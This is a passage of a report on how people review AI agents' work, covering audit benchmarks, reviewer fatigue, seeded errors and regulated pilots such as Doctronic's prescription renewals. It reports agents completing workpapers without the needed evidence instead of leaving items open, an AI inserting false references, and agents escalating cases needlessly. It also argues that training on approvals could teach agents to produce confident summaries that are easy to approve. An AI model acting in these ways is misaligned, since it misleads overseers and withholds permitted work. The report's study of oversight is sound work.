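The company is an unusual case because it has unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers looked at about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among "fleet operators",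 presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

The load on a tax firm's reviewers could double without anyone deciding to review less, just as nobody at the software company had to order silent approvals. If accountants must approve every return but have half the time for each, the review rate stays at 100%, but they may catch a smaller share of the errors.

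### False references in a Deloitte report

Consulting reports have no revert rate, and their errors may go unnoticed until an outsider checks them. In 2025 Deloitte published a report for the Australian government on a system meant to prevent welfare abuse. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, one of the firm's AI models had introduced inaccuracies. After the media questioned the citations, Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to refund part of its fee.

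The government had commissioned the report as an independent assurance review, so Deloitte was itself hired to check something. Normally, the firm would review its draft and the client would read the report before accepting it for publication. It isn't clear what either check involved in this case, or whether anyone was assigned to look up the references. AB magazine, published by the accountants' association ACCA, argues plausibly, though it is guessing, that AI mistakes of this sort probably get through because the review was vague rather than because there was none.

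A reviewer can easily catch a false reference by looking it up. But a reviewer used to human drafts may not bother, because a colleague who cites a book has usually at least seen it. She concentrates on the argument, and an invented source looks just like a real one. Checking 150 references at two minutes each would take five hours, and that work is easy to skip near a deadline. Software could confirm that each source exists, and a person could then check whether it supports the claim.

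### A second agent as the first reviewer

A second agent could check more than references, which might give reviewers a cleaner draft. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents complete and review audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their evidence and conclusions. The benchmark has 45 workpapers to complete and 45 to review. The six client companies are artificial, with an average of 179 files each, and auditors contributed more than 1,100 hours to building and checking the benchmark.

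A workpaper passes only if it meets every criterion on its checklist, which has ten on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 69.17% of runs. It attempted each task eight times and passed all eight on only 44.44% of the tasks. It met 95.84% of the criteria on average, so a typical failing workpaper had only one or two faults, and a tired reviewer might approve it.

A reviewer who only compared the figures quickly would also miss some of the faults. Agents sometimes checked a customer's payment against a client-prepared report instead of the bank statement. The amounts could match and the evidence would still be too weak, because the client wrote both documents. In other cases, the agents lacked the information for a procedure and filled in the workpaper with whatever they had, whereas an auditor would have left the item open.

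In the review tasks, each agent received the same 45 finished workpapers, which randomly chosen models had produced. It had to correct the errors and leave correct work alone. Thirteen already passed, so 32 needed repair. The table shows six of the ten reviewing agents. The last column gives each agent's pass rate when it completed workpapers itself.

| Reviewing agent | Passing after review | Net gain, out of 32 | Pass rate when completing |
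|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 (62.2%) | 15 | 69.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 (46.7%) | 8 | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 (42.2%) | 6 | 40.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 (37.8%) | 4 | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 (35.6%) | 3 | 44.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 (33.3%) | 2 | 43.6% |

Every agent raised the average score, but even Opus 5.5 left at least one known fault in more than half of the faulty workpapers, though it removed about 57% of the failures on individual criteria. These are net gains, since agents can also damage good work, and some workpapers scored lower after review. Each agent reviewed each workpaper only once, so small differences in the table may be luck.

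GPT-6 Astra's poor results on the review tests may be partly due to its settings. Huang and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort for those tests and didn't try higher settings. On completion tasks, raising the effort to the maximum increased its pass rate from 44% to 71%, at nearly three times the cost.

Three of the stronger agents, Opus 5.5, Sol and Astra, did seven to ten percentage points worse when they corrected a draft than when they started from a blank template. With only 45 tasks, these gaps are too small to be certain. If they are real, a firm would do better to have a second agent complete the workpaper independently, then send a person the places where the two versions differ.

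Comparing repeated attempts by one agent would also help catch some errors. Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks on every attempt, failed 13% on every attempt, and had mixed results on the other 43%. Comparing the attempts would often reveal an error in the tasks with mixed results. On the tasks it always failed, it may have made the same mistake each time, in which case the matching answers would falsely reassure a reviewer. Eight attempts cost about $26 in total, while an auditor takes an estimated two to twelve hours to complete a workpaper by hand.

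An agent's review is most useful if the human reviewer stays alert afterwards. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 60% of errors, and an agent first removes 47%, as Opus 5.5 did with faulty workpapers. If she still catches 60% of the rest, together they remove 79%. However, the remaining errors are probably harder to catch, and she may relax because she knows the agent has already checked the draft. If her catch rate falls to 40%, they still remove 68%. They remove fewer errors than she would alone only if her rate falls below about 25%.

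The traffic lights in the physicians' trial came from a first review by other models. The doctors who saw them scored higher, but they had also seen ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, so the lights may explain only part or none of the gain. It is also unclear how a green light on a wrong answer affects a reviewer, which is the case a firm should worry about most.

Review by an AI agent also creates work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the software developers studied checked whether AI comments on pull requests were valid. The study found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too many pull requests. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

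Huang and colleagues also did not measure how often human reviewers would have repaired the same workpapers, so the results can't show whether an agent could replace a reviewer. They do show where people are most needed. Across all models, 95% of attempts passed on a test of whether the client's accounting entries were complete, but only 8% passed on revenue and 4% on money owed by customers. Passing means only that a workpaper met the criteria on the checklist, so it may still contain other errors.

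### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Every arrangement so far relies on people who could do the work themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually destroys this ability. It builds on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is going on. She is then least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over.

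Applied to agents, the argument is that they produce plans, intermediate steps and results faster than anyone can follow. Most are fine, so the overseer gets used to approving them and relies on shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a correct one. Because the agent does the searching and reasoning, she gets less practice at both. Her judgement weakens, which makes the shortcuts more tempting. If the company then uses her approvals as a measure of success when training the agent, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

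Reviewers can get worse at catching errors through fatigue, a habit of approving, or loss of skill, and these problems differ in how long they last. A tired reviewer recovers after a break. A reviewer who has fallen into the habit of approving may need a jolt, such as discovering that she missed an error. A reviewer who has forgotten how to work out depreciation needs weeks of practice. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused a dangerous command less often late in a session. This is evidence for fatigue and habitual approval, but not for loss of skill, because a session is too short for someone to lose a skill.

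There is less evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on deskilling and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is different from reviewing a tax return, and none of the experiments in this section followed reviewers for months. The drop in comments at the software company has a simpler explanation than lost skill, since each reviewer had twice as much to read.

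The argument is stronger for people who haven't learned the job yet. Most of today's reviewers prepared returns or workpapers for years before agents were available. If agents take over the preparation, a new accountant may start as a reviewer without ever having done the work. The mammography study gives some idea of how much this could weaken review, since its inexperienced radiologists caught 20% of wrong suggestions and its very experienced ones caught 45%.

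Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that following an agent's actions and requests for permission is much more demanding than judging search results. They agree that better tools and explanations would help, but point out that an explanation is useful only if the reviewer reads it critically.

### Which remedies anyone has tested

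*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that proposes remedies but doesn't test them. The table shows how a tax firm might use the main ones, with the evidence from the studies in this section.

| Remedy | In a tax firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on doubtful items | Other models rate each entry, and the accountant sees a coloured light | A randomised trial with physicians found a gain of 7.6 points from a light and the model's benchmark accuracy together |
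| Friction at chosen points | The accountant must open the source document before approving a large deduction | Accenture and MIT tried a version with 140 professionals |
| Judging before seeing the draft | She decides the client's filing status before the agent's answer appears | Neither physician trial tested it |
| Seeded errors | The firm plants known mistakes in some drafts | Researchers use them to measure catch rates, but haven't shown here that they keep reviewers alert |
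| Rotation and breaks | She alternates between reviewing and other work | No test |
| Unaided practice | She prepares some returns without the agent | No test |

Friction means making approval slightly harder so that people stop to think. Fortune (2024) describes the experiment by Accenture and MIT, in which a tool put "speedbumps" into AI-generated text to prompt Accenture's researchers to look for errors. A firm has to choose carefully where to add friction, because people soon start clicking through warnings that appear on every field. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, so a software vendor has a commercial reason to leave friction out.

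Judging first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. An accountant who did this for a whole return would lose the time the agent saves, but she could do it for the few decisions that matter most, such as whether the client in the first section qualifies as head of household. Five decisions at two minutes each would add ten minutes to a half-hour review.

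A firm could measure its accountants' catch rate, which all the formulas in the earlier sections require, by seeding drafts with errors. Suppose a firm with 7,000 returns a season plants one error in every fiftieth draft, for a total of 140. If the accountants correct 84 of them, their catch rate is about 60%, plus or minus eight percentage points. The software must keep each original value and restore it before filing if the accountant misses the planted error.

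The planted errors also help the firm estimate how many real ones remain. In the earlier example of Tax AI's drafts, careful accountants corrected 40 errors and less careful ones corrected only 20, so the agent looked better with the less careful accountants when the filed return was the answer key. If the careful accountants caught 80% of the planted errors and the less careful ones caught 40%, the firm could estimate that the drafts contained about 50 real errors in both cases.

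The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. An extra zero on a wages line is much easier to spot than a missing deduction, so a firm that planted only errors like the extra zero would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It could instead plant errors that its agent has actually made, taken from a record of past corrections. These are probably still a little too easy, because somebody has already caught them once.

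A firm could also watch for falling review times or fewer disagreements with the agent, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Either could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the drafts have improved. Such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows the firm is timing her can leave a return open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because she has to find them.

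Regular practice without the agent adds little to an accountant's hours. If preparing a return by hand takes one and a half times as long as with the agent, doing one return in twenty by hand adds about 2.5%. The agent can draft the same returns without showing her the results. The firm can then compare the agent's drafts with her independent answers, and its accountants still know how to prepare a return.

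## When fewer checks are permitted: a law firm, a prescribing service and the tax preparer's signature

In regulated professions, a firm can't always decide alone that its agent needs less review. In England, a regulator has authorised a small law firm that provides its services through an agent. Utah has agreed to let an agent renew prescriptions, with physicians checking less as evidence accumulates. American tax preparers have no such arrangement, so the accountant who signs a return is responsible for it no matter how the firm checks its drafts.

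### Garfield: letters at £2 each

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, its first purely AI-based firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Its AI agent guides clients through the small claims process up to trial. The Law Gazette described the firm as having five employees. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* lists prices of £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for a claim form with the particulars of the claim.

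The client has to approve each step before Garfield takes it, but clients aren't professional reviewers. A plumber chasing an invoice can check the amount and the date, but he is less likely to notice that the claim names a customer personally when his contract was with her company. The SRA therefore can't rely on clients alone. It says the firm also has supervision and monitoring, with greater oversight in the launch phase. The agent can't propose case law, which should prevent invented precedents.

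Garfield reportedly planned to check every output at first and only a sample later. The SRA's announcement doesn't include this schedule or specify how long the launch phase lasts, what error rate the firm must reach, or what share of documents it must check afterwards.

The prices help explain why the firm would want to sample. If a solicitor's time costs £100 an hour, the £2 fee for a reminder pays for 72 seconds of it, while the £50 fee for a claim pays for half an hour. Garfield could have a solicitor read every claim but only a sample of the reminders. This would also focus review on the documents where mistakes do most harm, because if a debtor doesn't reply to a claim, the court can enter judgment without examining whether the debt is real.

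Named solicitors remain responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Checking fewer documents does not reduce either duty.

### Doctronic's three phases

Utah's arrangement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, is much more specific. The company's agent renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it won't intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the title. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up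 to a year.

A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets first proves his identity and photographs the bottle. The agent compares the label with pharmacy dispensing records from the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in his health. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

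The agent escalates a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case is complex or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The agreement reduces review of all other cases in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
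| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

Two press accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement requires review for 250 patients in total, across about 190 drugs in at least nine classes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase.

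### What a clean first phase would prove

Suppose physicians check one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no errors. By the 3/*n* bound, the error rate is below about 1.2%, so up to 1,200 of 100,000 renewals could be wrong. If the physicians catch only 80% of errors, that limit rises to 1,500. If the second phase also finds no errors, the total reaches 1,250 patients and the limit falls to 240, assuming the reviewers catch every error.

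These limits also depend on the first patients resembling later ones. People who try an AI prescribing service early may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who use it once it is routine.

An error rate averaged over all drugs is a poor measure of the error rate for the dangerous ones. If blood thinners make up 2% of renewals, the first 250 would include about five. Five checks without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 45%. The rule Becker's reported would have given each drug class its own 1.2% limit, but would have required at least 2,250 reviews.

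### Agreement with physicians

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the agent recommended about 720 for renewal and escalated 280. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655. For the other 65, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

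A second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned. Counting approval by either physician raises the figure from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because nobody reviewed the 655 approved renewals a second time, and a second physician might have objected to some of them.

The remaining 3% would amount to 3,000 in 100,000 renewals. The sample was small, and if it contained 250 renewals, for instance, the true share could be from about 1.4% to 6%. A disagreement does not necessarily mean the renewal was harmful, since a physician who wants a blood test may still approve the same tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

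However, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. If they saw the agent's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have increased agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with one another, and that an independent evaluation has begun. But clinicians who agree with one another can all be wrong if they see the same incomplete record.

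That is a real possibility here, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not his kidney function or the notes from his last hospital stay. If his kidneys are failing and he doesn't know it, the agent and the physician may both approve the wrong dose. SNAP reviewers can likewise miss a job that an applicant never mentions. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the agent is safe to use independently.

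The state considered requiring access to the patient's medical record, or a free video visit, for renewal. It preferred to have Doctronic recommend one or the other and record why patients decline. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most. The state also notes that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions without full records. The comparison is fair for access, but the state concedes that missing information matters most in the long-term illnesses the pilot treats.

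The memorandum also proposes stricter rules for particular drugs. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would need recent laboratory results on file and would have to answer questions about bleeding, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. The state had described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original selection seems to have been less cautious than that description suggested.

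### Who decides when to move on

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum rate. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials say the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins, and they decide what counts as consistent.

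Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months, so the state hasn't hurried. Doctronic has reason to want the later phases, because the $4 it charges for a renewal would pay for less than two and a half minutes of a physician's time at $100 an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That review answers the board's objection to phase one, but not its worry about what comes after. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also warned that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous.

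Doctronic may also change the agent between phases. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases physicians thought the agent had escalated needlessly. Those cases are about 9% of all requests, and if the agent began approving them, they would make up roughly one renewal in nine. The earlier agreement rate wouldn't cover them. The company also hopes to add more drugs. Each change calls for a new round of full review, at least for the cases it affects.

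Utah's newer pilots have clearer rules. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an agreement with Nolla Health, whose agent prescribes acne treatments. Two physicians review every prescription at first. To advance, the agent must agree with the reviewing physician at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug. In the last phase, physicians still review at least 10% of cases.

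Doctronic's 91% would fail that standard and its 97% would pass, so a numerical threshold is useful only if the agreement also says how to count a second opinion. The rule on hard stops is stricter, but its value depends on how many patients who should trigger one apply. If only ten did and the agent caught them all, it might still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run.

### Liability for a wrong renewal

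Utah has promised not to take action against a physician just because she is the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue Doctronic. But the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms that clarify liability.

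Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the agent, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't worked out whether a company in this position has a physician's responsibility. The British and American arrangements differ most on accountability, because a Garfield client knows which solicitors are accountable, while a Doctronic patient might have to go to court to establish who is.

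### What the preparer's signature commits her to

American tax law has no equivalent of Utah's phases. When a firm prepares a return for pay, the preparer with primary responsibility for its overall accuracy must sign it. Accountants, lawyers and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) must also follow Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who practise before the IRS, which require due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. An accountant may rely in good faith on what a client tells her, but must ask questions if the information looks wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. The Treasury can censure, suspend or disbar her for violations.

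Circular 230 presumes that an accountant was diligent if she relied on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. An AI agent isn't a person, so the presumption may not protect an accountant who relies on one. A 2024 proposal by the Treasury and the IRS to revise the circular would have required practitioners to understand the benefits and risks of the technology they use. Both provisions make the accountant responsible for judging how far to trust her tools.

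Under the tax code, a preparer who understates a client's tax by taking a position without adequate legal support can also owe a penalty of $1,000 or half her fee for the return, whichever is greater. If she was reckless or did it on purpose, the penalty rises to $5,000 or 75% of the fee.

She can escape the smaller penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. One factor is whether her firm's normal procedures would rarely let such an error through. A firm with good sampling results might use them to excuse an isolated mistake, but under the regulations that argument fails when the same or a similar error appears on numerous returns. Agents are most likely to make these repeated errors, because an agent that gets a rule wrong is likely to misapply it for every client the rule affects.

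For some claims, the preparer has specific duties on every return. The client in the first section wants to file as head of household, so her accountant must make reasonable inquiries if the facts are in doubt, keep a record of the answers, and complete Form 8867, a due diligence checklist. The same duties apply to the child tax credit, the earned income credit and the main education credit. The penalty is $500 for each failure, adjusted for inflation, and the accountant can owe it even if the boy did live with his mother.

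Suppose a firm has 1,000 head-of-household returns and its accountants look at a random fifth. If nobody carries out these duties on the other 800, the penalties could reach $400,000 before the inflation adjustment. An agent could save much of the time by asking the client the questions and storing the answers. The accountant would still need to see the answers before signing, because she has to judge whether they make sense.

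The preparer who signs a return doesn't have to retype every number. A firm could have software match all the wages against the W-2s and an accountant recheck a sample of them, so that she can concentrate on filing status, unusual deductions and missing facts. She would still review every return, but each review would take less time.

### What a vendor's guarantee buys

Vendors of tax agents, including Magnetic in June 2026, have begun to offer accuracy guarantees, as Intuit does for TurboTax. A firm with such a guarantee might be tempted to check less.

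A vendor could afford to guarantee its returns without having an especially accurate agent. Suppose 1% of 100,000 returns are wrong, the IRS notices a tenth of the errors, and the vendor pays an average of $200 for each one noticed. The guarantee then costs the vendor $20,000, or 20 cents a return, while 1,000 clients have wrong returns. Fully reviewing all 100,000 returns would take 50,000 hours, as in the first section.

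A payment under the vendor's guarantee might cover the client's penalty, but it wouldn't lift an accountant's suspension. The guarantee could still prevent some errors by giving the vendor an incentive to improve its agent, though at 20 cents a return that incentive is small.

### Returning to full review

| | Garfield | Doctronic | Tax preparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Processes for checking quality, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | Rates of agreement with physicians, without a pass mark | Diligence on each return |
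| When checks may fall | After a launch phase of unstated length | After 250 patients, then 1,000 more, if the state is satisfied | No set point |
| Response if errors rise | The SRA monitors the firm | The state can change or cancel the agreement | The preparer must already exercise diligence on every return |
| Who is responsible | Named solicitors | Doctronic, though courts haven't tested how far | The signing preparer, while the client owes any missing tax |

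Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't say how many errors would bring back full review. A numerical rule would be easy to write. Suppose Doctronic renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and physicians check about 800 a month in phase three. At an acceptable error rate of 1%, physicians who catch every error would find about eight a month. The state could require full review whenever they find 16 or more in a month.

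At a true rate of 1%, chance alone would trigger this rule in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the rate doubled to 2%, the rule would trigger in slightly more than half of months, so the state would usually notice within two months. A rare but deadly error needs a separate rule that is triggered by a single case.

Doctronic would also need physicians ready to do the work. At five minutes a renewal, checking 800 a month takes about 67 hours, and checking all 8,300 takes nearly 700 hours. If it had let most of its reviewers go after phase two, it would have to stop renewing prescriptions until it found replacements, and patients could run out of medicine.
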